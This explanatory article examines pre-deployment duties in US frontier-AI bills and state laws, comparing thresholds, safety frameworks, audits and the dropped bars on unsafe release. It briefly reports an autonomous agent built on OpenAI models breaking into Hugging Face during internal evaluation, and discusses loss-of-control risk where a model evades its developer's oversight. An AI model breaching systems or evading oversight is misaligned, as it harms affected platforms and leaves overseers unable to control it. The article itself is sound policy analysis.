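# Pre-deployment duties in proposed US frontier-AI laws

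## What a pre-deployment duty is, and where US law stands

A pre-deployment duty is a legal obligation that the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model must meet before it releases the model to others. Such duties range from posting a document on a website to waiting for a government license. Other industries have long had them. In the United States, for example, a drug maker may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. Congress has so far enacted nothing comparable for the most capable AI models. Some states have passed laws, and the European Union has rules for general-purpose models. Since July 2026, members of Congress have put forward a series of bills and drafts that differ widely in what a company would have to do before release.

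### Frontier models and the compute line

The bills cover only a small group of models. A foundation model is an AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that users can adapt to many different tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than a set amount of computing power, or "compute". The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Reps. Jay Obernolte (R-Calif.) and Lori Trahan (D-Mass.) introduced in July, sets the threshold at a total of 10^26 arithmetic operations. That total includes the original training run and any later rounds of training that substantially modify the model. If each chip sustained 5 × 10^14 operations a second, a cluster of 100,000 chips would cross the threshold after about 23 days.

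Compute is useful to legislators because a company budgets it before training begins and can count it afterwards, so the company can tell in advance whether the law will apply. Nobody can measure a model's capabilities until the model exists, and even then the result depends on the test. More compute has also generally produced more capable models. The state bills took the idea of using compute from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules from the Washington think tank CSIS.

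Compute is only a proxy for danger. As training methods improve, developers can achieve the same capability with fewer operations, so a dangerous model can fall below a fixed threshold. The FRONTIER Act requires a new Under Secretary of Commerce to consider these efficiency gains when reviewing the threshold every two years, but it allows that official only to raise it. Raising the threshold would exempt weaker models from the law as large training runs become common, but it would not bring small, efficient models that are dangerous under the law.

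The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual US figure. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill on emergency shutdowns, instead covers systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Many texts also reserve the heavier duties for "large" or "very large" developers, which they define by revenue and spending.

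### Deployment and internal use

The FRONTIER Act defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Giving the model to an outside laboratory mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment. Use by the developer's own staff does not count either, regardless of its length or purpose.

That gap matters because harm can begin before release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The breach started during an internal evaluation involving an unreleased model, so a duty due at deployment would not yet have applied. Sponsors introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after the disclosure, but the bill covers systems offered to third parties and incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured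 testing". Broadband Breakfast asks whether it would cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

Some bills address internal use separately. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a newer draft, the SAFE AI Act, would go further and require testing before internal deployment as well.

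### Catastrophic risk

The duties concern catastrophic risk, which the FRONTIER Act defines as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve weapons assistance, autonomous harmful conduct or loss of control. Weapons assistance means the model gives help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, and that help is not publicly available. Autonomous harmful conduct means the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Loss of control means the model evades the control of its developer or user.

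The state texts are similar. CSIS found that every US bill in its comparison covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes committed with little human control, and that most also cover loss of control. The casualty threshold is between 50 and 100 people. EU rules also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

The legal definition of catastrophic risk therefore excludes much of what people worry about in AI. Under the federal wording, many small harms count as a catastrophe only if they arise from one incident. A fall in share prices does not count as property loss, and a model that repeats what anyone can already find elsewhere does not create a catastrophic risk. The definition also sets no numerical threshold for how likely the harm must be, so the developer and anyone who checks its work must judge what is "material".

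### Five kinds of duty, from lightest to heaviest

1. Publish. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks, their written protocols for handling catastrophic risk, since January 2026.
2. Assess. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would have to assess each model for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk and review the results when deciding whether to deploy it.
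3. Submit to a check by an outsider. Illinois will require an annual independent audit from 2028.
4. Hand the model to government. The SAFE AI Act draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release.
5. Obtain permission, or refrain from release. Under the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill from Adam Schiff (D-Calif.), a developer could not release an advanced model without approval.

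The California and Illinois dates come from *United States*, a guide by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. The accounts of SAFE and MONITOR come from Hashim and colleagues.

The developer has less control over the release decision further up the scale. A company that publishes and assesses still decides alone. An outside check puts someone else's opinion on file, and handing over the model gives officials knowledge they would otherwise lack, but neither duty by itself prevents a release. Only the fifth step gives someone else a veto.

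That veto comes in two forms. A license requires an official's approval before a model is released, while a stop power allows the release unless an official blocks it in time. If the government is slow or short of staff, release is delayed under a license but goes ahead under a stop power. The FRONTIER Act contains the weaker form, a stop power. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk".

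A rule's place on the scale does not determine whether it is binding. Government testing before release already happens in the United States, but it is voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate models before public release. CSIS notes that the executive order of June 2026 on such access is also voluntary. These arrangements are at step four, but a company could withdraw from them. A compulsory check may also come after release. Illinois will require an annual audit, which could easily fall months after a given model is released.

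### Three kinds of outside check

The third and fourth steps involve outsiders, and people in the debate often use "audit", "assessment" and "evaluation" interchangeably. Suppose a developer's safety framework commits it to spend two weeks testing whether each model can help with biological weapons, and to add filters if the model scores above a set threshold. In a compliance audit, an outside firm checks whether the staff tested for two weeks and added the filters if the model scored above the threshold. In an adequacy assessment, the outsider judges whether the testing period, the threshold and the filters are adequate. In a capability test, someone asks the model the dangerous questions and records what it can do.

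The results can differ. A developer can pass a compliance audit by following a worthless framework exactly, while another may break its own rules on a model that turns out to be harmless. A capability test alone doesn't show whether the safeguards around a dangerous model will hold once it has millions of users.

The FRONTIER Act separates the first two checks. A large developer would hire an auditor every year to report whether it had "substantially complied" with its framework. A very large developer would also hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body with a Commerce Department license, to judge whether its framework and safeguards are adequate. They are adequate if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. That is partly a value judgment, so two competent assessors could agree on every test result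 and still disagree about adequacy.

These terms are easily confused. CSIS describes "third-party model evaluations" as experts testing a model's performance and vulnerabilities, and lists Illinois as a state that requires them. But according to Tam, Illinois requires a compliance audit. The White House has added to the confusion. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that six AI companies that signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September agreed on 3 December to hire "an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the month, a phrase that could describe any of the three checks.

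### The position in December 2026

The US has no federal frontier-AI statute. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list last updated in August, includes dozens of bills but only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which deals with sexual images published without consent. Binding duties come from the states. California's law is in force, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's audits begin a year later. Michigan and Massachusetts had bills pending when CSIS closed its survey in June.

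The main federal proposals from the second half of 2026 stood as follows on 4 December.

| Proposal | Lead sponsors | Status | Heaviest duty before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | House bill since 23 July, in committee; Trahan has a revised version without Obernolte | Outside check (step 3), plus an emergency stop power |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | House bill since 23 July, in committee | None on the scale; companies must keep a means of shutdown |
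| MONITOR Act | Schiff (D) | Senate bill, announced 3 December | Approval (step 5) |
| SAFE AI Act | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | Discussion draft | Government testing and a power to block (steps 4 and 5) |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Bills in both houses since September | Prohibition (step 5) |
| National AI Charter Act | Jayapal (D) | Written framework, no bill | Approval for high-risk systems (step 5) |

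Older bills on government testing, including the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, are also before Congress. Sen. Mark Warner (D-Va.) has his own "SAFE AI Act", which is separate from the House draft. Crowell & Moring describe it as a plan for testing led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

All of these bills will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next one. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 in the November elections, and won the Senate by 56 to 44. They will still need Republican votes to pass most legislation, because ending debate on most Senate bills takes 60 votes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so Democrats would need about 30 House Republicans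 and 11 Republican senators.

Trump could well veto a federal bill. On 14 September he dismissed AI executives' calls for a slowdown and called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*). He prefers what he calls "self-policing", mainly through the September accord. His administration has also worked against state rules. In February it told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier-AI bill there, which then died (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

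In June, however, the administration used export controls to bar people who are not US citizens from two Anthropic models. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's approval step as "in effect formalizing" the administration's current approach. That description seems too strong for the June order, which companies are free to ignore, but it suggests that the White House is closer to the bills in practice than in the president's statements.

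Members of Congress also had no consensus in early December on which core ideas would survive into a final law, or on preemption (the displacement of state law by federal law), according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's revision would displace only weaker state laws and keep stricter ones, which is known as floor preemption. Hashim and colleagues report that MONITOR and the SAFE draft would also leave stronger state laws in place. Obernolte has not put his name to the revised version.

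## The state laws behind the federal proposals: California, New York and Illinois

Much of what the federal bills would require appeared first in state legislatures. In June 2026, a month before they introduced the FRONTIER Act, Obernolte and Trahan were circulating a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, compared the draft with state laws in *Frontier AI Goes Federal* and found that its rules for frontier models closely followed those of California, New York and Illinois. The California and New York laws are much less demanding than the bills that preceded them. Legislators in both states passed a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm, but neither ban is law today.

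### SB 1047: reasonable care and a bar on release

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), by state senator Scott Wiener (D-San Francisco), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, and expensive modified versions of them. Before training a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, build in a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol, an early form of what later laws call a safety framework.

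The bill relied heavily on "reasonable care", the standard courts use in negligence cases, which is based on what a sensible developer would have done in the same position. The protocol had to set out protections that would meet the developer's duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing "critical harm". Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of such harm and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from crimes that a model committed with limited human oversight; and other harms of similar gravity. The bill listed four factors for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care: the quality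 of its protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how it compared with developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks.

A separate clause prohibited developers from making a model publicly or commercially available if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. It also prohibited them from using such a model themselves, except for training, evaluation or legal compliance.

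The bar on release went further than the duty of care. Suppose a developer's tests show that a model can guide a novice through most of the steps of making a pathogen, and that its filters miss one such request in twenty. If the developer used the best filters known, it may well have taken reasonable care. But if the remaining risk was still unreasonable, the bar would have prohibited the release.

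However, no official would have had to approve anything. The developer would have judged the risk itself and sent the Attorney General a signed statement of compliance within 30 days after first using or releasing the model. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance once a year. The Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction and, where a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. Since the state would usually have learned the details after release, the bar would have worked mainly by making companies fear a later lawsuit.

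### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom, in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), objected chiefly to the bill's scope. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he thought could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might prove equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wrote that any rule should be based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

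Newsom wrote in his veto message that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences. He did not argue against binding rules as such, or single out the duty of care or the bar on release. Wiener replied that the veto left companies facing "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", Legal Dive reported. According to CSIS, the bill had met significant industry pushback, and the shutdown requirement was among its most controversial parts.

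The threshold was probably not the whole problem. The law Newsom signed a year later keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but drops the $100 million cost test, so by that measure it could cover more models than SB 1047 would have. In the law's findings, the California Legislature conceded that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and it left the matter to later legislation. The two bills differed more in what they required covered developers to do.

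### SB 53: the company writes the standard

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), also by Wiener, followed an expert report on frontier AI that Newsom had commissioned after the veto. CSIS notes that the report put its weight on transparency, along with outside evaluation of models and protection for whistleblowers. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025. It sets no general start date of its own, and as GovBuddy's *SB 53* explains, most California bills then take effect on the following 1 January. (CSIS gives January 2027, which is when the first annual state reports under the law begin.)

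The law covers frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. CSIS reported that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked only three models above the computing threshold: Grok 3 and Grok 4 from xAI, and GPT-4.5 from OpenAI. CSIS concluded that the law would in practice cover only those two companies. This is probably an undercount, because Epoch's figures are outside estimates, while the statute depends on the computing a developer actually used, includes later rounds of training, and applies as soon as a large enough training run begins.

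SB 53 covers a narrower set of risks than SB 1047 in at least one respect. SB 1047 covered cases in which a model gave a person precise instructions for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. SB 53 leaves these cases out because it counts a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, or if the model has evaded its developer's or user's control.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies when a model crosses one, how it reviews both before deciding to deploy, and how it uses outside assessors. It must also cover technical standards, updates to the framework, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), safety incidents, internal governance, and the risks of the company's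 own use of its models.

The company must describe its approach to each of these topics, but the statute sets no minimum standard, so the duty to comply is only as strict as what the company wrote. For example, one developer might promise to withhold any model that scores above 20 percent on a virology test until its filters pass inspection, while another promises only that its executives will consider the test results. If each then releases a model that scores 30 percent, with no filters, the first has broken the law and the second has probably complied.

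A developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. As written, this rule appears to let a developer loosen a commitment, release the model, and publish the change weeks later. The developer would have to defend the change publicly, but no official could refuse it.

Every frontier developer must publish a report "before, or concurrently with, deploying" a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report needs little more than the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses, any restrictions, and a way to contact the company. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can include this information in the "system card" that many companies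 already publish with a model. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it describes and justifies the redactions.

The report may be published at the same time as the model, so people outside the company may have no time to read it first. SB 53 also requires less supporting evidence than the vetoed SB 1047 would have. SB 1047 would have required developers to keep test records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests, and to give the Attorney General the unredacted protocol on request. SB 53 requires summaries. Companies must keep unredacted copies for five years, but the law does not expressly give the state a right to see them on request.

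Under California's law, as in the FRONTIER Act, a company that runs a new model only for its own staff has not deployed it, so it does not have to produce a release report. Its framework must still explain how it manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it specifies. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

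California's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, when a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report a serious safety incident, or breaks its own framework. For a company that only just qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, and for the biggest companies it is a far smaller share. Smaller frontier developers must also publish reports, but the penalty section does not apply to them. Unlike SB 1047, the section does not provide for injunctions.

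### New York's RAISE Act: a bar that the legislature passed and then repealed

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or through serious crimes that a model committed without meaningful human intervention. Before deployment, developers also had to put appropriate safeguards in place, publish their safety protocols, and keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. Fines ran up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same amounts that SB 1047's percentages would have produced for a $100 million training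 run.

"Deploy" in this version included the developer's own use of a model, so a company could not avoid the prohibition by keeping a dangerous model in-house. But the definition exempted training and evaluation, as SB 1047 had, so even these stricter texts might not have covered the internal evaluation in which the Hugging Face breach began.

Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) describes the New York prohibition as "strict liability" and lists it as a key difference from SB 53. The term is accurate in that a developer could have breached the clause despite taking every precaution. But it suggests more certainty than the clause offered, because a court would still have had to decide whether the risk was unreasonable, and much of the argument would have resembled an ordinary negligence case.

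Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amend it. New York governors can agree on such changes with legislators when signing a bill, and the legislature then passes them as a "chapter amendment". In her memorandum, Hochul complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026.

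The New York State Assembly's *Assembly Bill 9449* (2026), the Assembly's version of the amendment, repeals the whole 2025 article and substitutes one whose transparency duties follow SB 53 almost word for word. The new article drops the bar on release, the duty to install appropriate safeguards and the duty to keep repeatable test records, and its definition of "deploy" no longer includes internal use. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The 2025 text was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after signature, so the bar was in force for eight days at most.

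New York kept or added some provisions that California lacks. Its developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic in the framework, and they must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, where California usually allows 15 days. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law, and a company that wants to report on internal use less often than every three months needs that office's agreement. Davis Wright Tremaine says the department has broad power to make rules. The department might use that power to define an adequate description more precisely, but it would be surprising if it could use a regulation to restore a bar that the legislature had just repealed.

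### Illinois and Utah

Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, keeps the same core of published frameworks, release reports and incident reports, and adds a yearly independent audit of large developers from 2028. The auditor must be an independent third party but does not need the license that the federal draft would require. Before the bill was signed, Future of Privacy Forum noted that Illinois has no system for licensing or supervising auditors. Repeat violations carry penalties of up to $3 million, as in New York.

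An earlier draft of the RAISE Act, printed by the New York State Senate, shows what a compliance audit like the one in Illinois can involve. It would have required a yearly report, signed by the lead auditor, with a detailed assessment of the developer's steps to comply, any noncompliance, recommendations for fixing it, and an assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible had real authority. SB 1047 had a nearly identical list. New York's legislators removed the RAISE Act's audit clause before passing the bill. According to CSIS, a similar clause was added to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed before the final text.

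The scope of such an audit depends on the duties in the law. SB 1047's auditor would have checked compliance with the duty of care and the bar on release, and so would almost certainly have had to consider whether a model was too dangerous. Illinois has audits but, as far as the published comparisons show, no such bar, so its auditors will mostly compare a company's conduct with the company's own document.

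Utah's HB 286 would have brought a lighter version of the same rules to a Republican state. As Broadband Breakfast describes it, the bill used the same compute threshold and put its heaviest duties on companies that earned $500 million or more a year. Those companies would have had to publish a public safety plan and report safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The sponsor, Rep. Doug Fiefia (R), added a child protection plan for popular chatbots and a right for whistleblowers to sue. A House committee approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate after the White House called it "an unfixable bill" in its letter of 12 February 2026.

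Nothing in that account of HB 286 suggests that the bill barred releases or required audits. Utah's experience suggests that limiting a state bill to disclosure may not protect it from federal opposition. The administration seems to have objected to a state regulating frontier developers at all.

### What dropped out, and what replaced it

| Text | Outcome | Bar on release at unreasonable risk | Public report on each model | Annual outside audit | Maximum fine |
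|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Vetoed | Yes | No; statement to the Attorney General after release | Yes | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% |
| RAISE Act as passed (New York, 2025) | Signed, then replaced | Yes | No; protocol published, test records kept | No | $10 million, then $30 million |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | In force since January 2026 | No | Yes | No | $1 million |
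| RAISE Act as amended (New York, 2026) | In effect from 1 January 2027 | No | Yes | No | $3 million for repeat violations |
| SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | Signed; audits from 2028 | None listed in the published comparisons | Yes | Yes | $3 million for repeat violations |

Between 2024 and 2026, the ban on unsafe release disappeared and the fines shrank. Disclosure requirements remained and became more regular, since the later laws call for a risk summary with every new model, which SB 1047 did not require developers to publish. SB 1047 included audits, the later California and New York laws dropped them, and Illinois restored them. A pending Michigan bill also includes audits, according to CSIS, while one in Massachusetts follows California in asking developers only to disclose whether they used outside assessors.

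The standard for release is now in the company's framework instead of the statute. The developer can make it strict, vague or conditional, and the state can enforce only what the developer chose to write.

### The case for the change

The best argument for dropping the bar is that nobody knows how to apply it. Experts have no agreed way to calculate the chance that a given model will help someone kill a hundred people, or to decide how high a chance is unreasonable. With a standard this loose and a possible $30 million fine, a company might hold back a useful model for months, or release a dangerous one because its lawyers thought they could win the case. This was part of Hochul's complaint about specificity. The AI Alliance, an industry group, went further in opposing the RAISE Act as passed, arguing that developers cannot foresee every harmful use of a product. It predicted that companies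 would stop offering advanced models in New York and that the paperwork would distract staff from finding and reducing risks, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. The prediction that companies would withdraw their models was never tested.

Disclosure could also help produce the knowledge needed for a future standard. The legislature observed in SB 53's findings that major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. If every large company has to describe its thresholds, tests and test results, regulators can compare them, and the better practices may in time become the standard for reasonable care. SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year.

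Disclosure rules are also easier to enforce. An attorney general can show that a report is missing, or that a company promised two weeks of testing and tested for three days, without having to convince a judge how likely a catastrophe is.

Disclosure bills were also politically feasible. CSIS observes that the most demanding state proposals failed, while more modest ones, which mirror what companies already do, became law. A ban on unsafe releases protects no one if the governor vetoes it. Companies also spend less complying with nearly identical rules in two large states than they would with two different sets of rules.

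### The case against it

Critics reply that a law that mirrors existing practice changes little. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), preferred the RAISE Act's bar on release because it "would provide recourse against companies that fail to protect the public". The group also wanted federal agencies to be able to turn good industry practice into minimum standards. Four months later, New York had adopted California's approach.

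Some evidence suggests that testing practice was weak. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, which found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, and its index dates from before SB 53 took effect, when disclosure was voluntary. Still, SB 53 doesn't require a company that tests little to test more. The company can satisfy much of the law by disclosing how little it tests, though publicity might shame it into doing more.

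The present laws may even encourage vagueness. A detailed promise gives the Attorney General more to enforce than a general one, so a cautious lawyer would advise a company to promise less. The requirement to describe each topic limits how vague a framework can be, and New York's requirement for detail limits it further, but neither state has a rule under which a framework fails simply because it would allow a dangerous model to be released.

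The objection about vagueness also seems weaker than its supporters suggest. Courts decide what is "unreasonable" in cases about cars, drugs and buildings, often with poor evidence about probabilities. SB 1047 gave them four factors to consider. New York could have answered Hochul's complaint by adding similar guidance and keeping the prohibition, at least for clear cases, such as a model that has no working safeguards and is capable of mass harm according to the developer's own tests. In their published objections, neither Hochul nor Newsom explained why the prohibition had to be removed entirely.

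The states gave up a modest amount of power to act before a release and more power to act after something goes wrong. Neither SB 1047's bar on release nor the original RAISE Act's would have required a company to wait for anyone's approval, and officials would seldom have known enough to seek an injunction in time. After an incident, however, an attorney general could have argued under either bill that the company should never have released the model, and could have used detailed test records to prove it. Under the laws that replaced them, the state has to find a missing document, a false statement, a late incident report or a broken promise. A developer that followed and honestly described a weak framework would have committed no violation, although SB 53 leaves existing legal remedies in place and victims could still try to sue for negligence.

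## The FRONTIER Act: frameworks, release reports and licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) builds on the state laws, under which a developer writes its own safety framework and must follow it. Its main addition is the independent verification organization (IVO), a licensed outside body that would judge whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. A developer could still release a model without waiting for that judgment.

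Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and was also referred to the Science Committee. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped in September for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. The bill was still in committee on 4 December.

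### Three tiers of developer

The text that went to the U.S. House of Representatives defines a frontier developer by the same compute threshold that California uses. Two higher tiers depend on the developer's revenue and AI spending, including its affiliates', over the preceding 36 months. Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Test | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
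| Frontier developer | More than 10^26 training operations | Release report; reports of critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Published framework; annual compliance audit; quarterly summary of risk from internal use; registration |
| Very large frontier developer | Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing adequacy assessment by an IVO |

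California's heavier duties depend only on revenue, with a threshold of $500 million in the previous year. A laboratory that spent $3 billion over three years and earned $60 million would fall below that threshold but would count as large under the federal bill. A laboratory that spent the same amount and sold nothing would not count as large under the federal bill, because a developer must meet both the spending and revenue tests. That gap could matter for a company that keeps its best models for its own research.

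The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the money thresholds but, as with the compute threshold, could not lower them. This limit conflicts with an instruction in the same clause to set each threshold so that it covers the developers "whose activities present catastrophic risk". Covering those developers might require a lower threshold.

Most of the duties would start well after enactment. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write rules on frameworks and verifiers, and existing large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. The duty to hire an IVO would begin a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an organization with room for a client, so it would never begin if no organization qualified. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027 and the first such license came on 1 January 2028, very large developers would need a verifier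 by 1 January 2029.

### The framework

Section 4(a) requires a large developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that applies to all its frontier models. Most of the topics the framework must cover, from risk thresholds to the security of model weights, come from California's SB 53.

The company must also explain how it reviews its test results to decide whether to deploy a model and whether to use it internally. This part of the framework comes closest to a release rule, but the bill doesn't specify any result that should lead the company to hold a model back. As in California, a developer could simply promise that its executives will consider the results.

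The bill goes further than California in directing the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, frameworks must conform to these requirements, although section 4(a) does not repeat this.

The rules must address every topic in section 4(a), so the Under Secretary could probably require developers to set numerical thresholds, or to finish testing before any decision to deploy. Rules that prescribed the values of those thresholds would be harder to defend in court, because section 4(a) refers to thresholds "utilized by such developer" and Trahan's office describes the rulemaking power as "narrow".

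The bill repeats California's 30-day rule on changes to a framework, so a developer could loosen a commitment before a release and explain the change afterwards. Its fines can be heavier because each day counts as a separate violation, at up to $1 million each. A company that dropped a promised safeguard and left the model on sale for 60 days could owe up to $60 million, while California might treat the same breach as a single violation, with a maximum fine of $1 million.

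### The release report

Every frontier developer must publish a report "before, or concurrently with," deploying a new or substantially modified model. The report covers the same basic facts that California requires, such as intended uses and restrictions. It must also describe each catastrophic-risk assessment the developer made under its framework, including the results and the role of any third party. A developer below the large tier need not have a framework, so its report could contain nothing about such assessments.

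A modification is "substantial" if it significantly changes how the company deploys the model and calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Releasing the model's weights or adding a feature can qualify. The definition is partly circular, because a company that decides a new feature needs no assessment also decides that it owes no report. The Under Secretary would have to write criteria for these decisions.

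Developers may redact trade secrets, details of their safeguards, and information that bears on cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction and send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. California's law does not expressly give the state access to unredacted copies. The bill is less clear about audit reports. Its audit clause calls for sending the Under Secretary a redacted report, but its general clause on redactions appears to require the full version as well.

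The bill would also let a developer postpone publishing its report if it supplied the model under confidentiality terms for reasons of security or national security and gave the Under Secretary the report no later than the deployment. For example, a company might give forty banks and power utilities early access to a model that finds software flaws, so that they could repair their systems before attackers obtained similar tools. The bill sets no limit on the delay and gives the Under Secretary no express power to reject the company's reasons. The public might therefore learn nothing about the model's risks for a year while dozens of organizations used it.

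A separate clause prohibits developers from knowingly making inaccurate statements in a release report. It excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

The registration clause is the only ordinary duty written as a ban. A large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement and payment of a fee. This resembles a license, but the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, not its models, and the bill states no ground on which the Under Secretary may refuse it. The fine for violating the ban is $10,000 a day, a hundredth of the maximum for violating a framework.

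### The compliance audit and the quarterly summary

Under the bill, the auditor who checks a large developer's compliance with its framework must have experience working with experts in frontier-model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to its records, systems and staff, although it may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must explain any material departure from the framework and assess whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

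The auditor does not need a license. As in Illinois, the yearly audit could come many months after a given model's release.

The quarterly summary of risks from internal use goes to the Under Secretary, who must review it. As in New York, the developer needs an official's agreement to report less often. But the developer need not report before it starts using a new model, so it could begin using one for its own research the day after sending a summary and not mention it until the next summary three months later.

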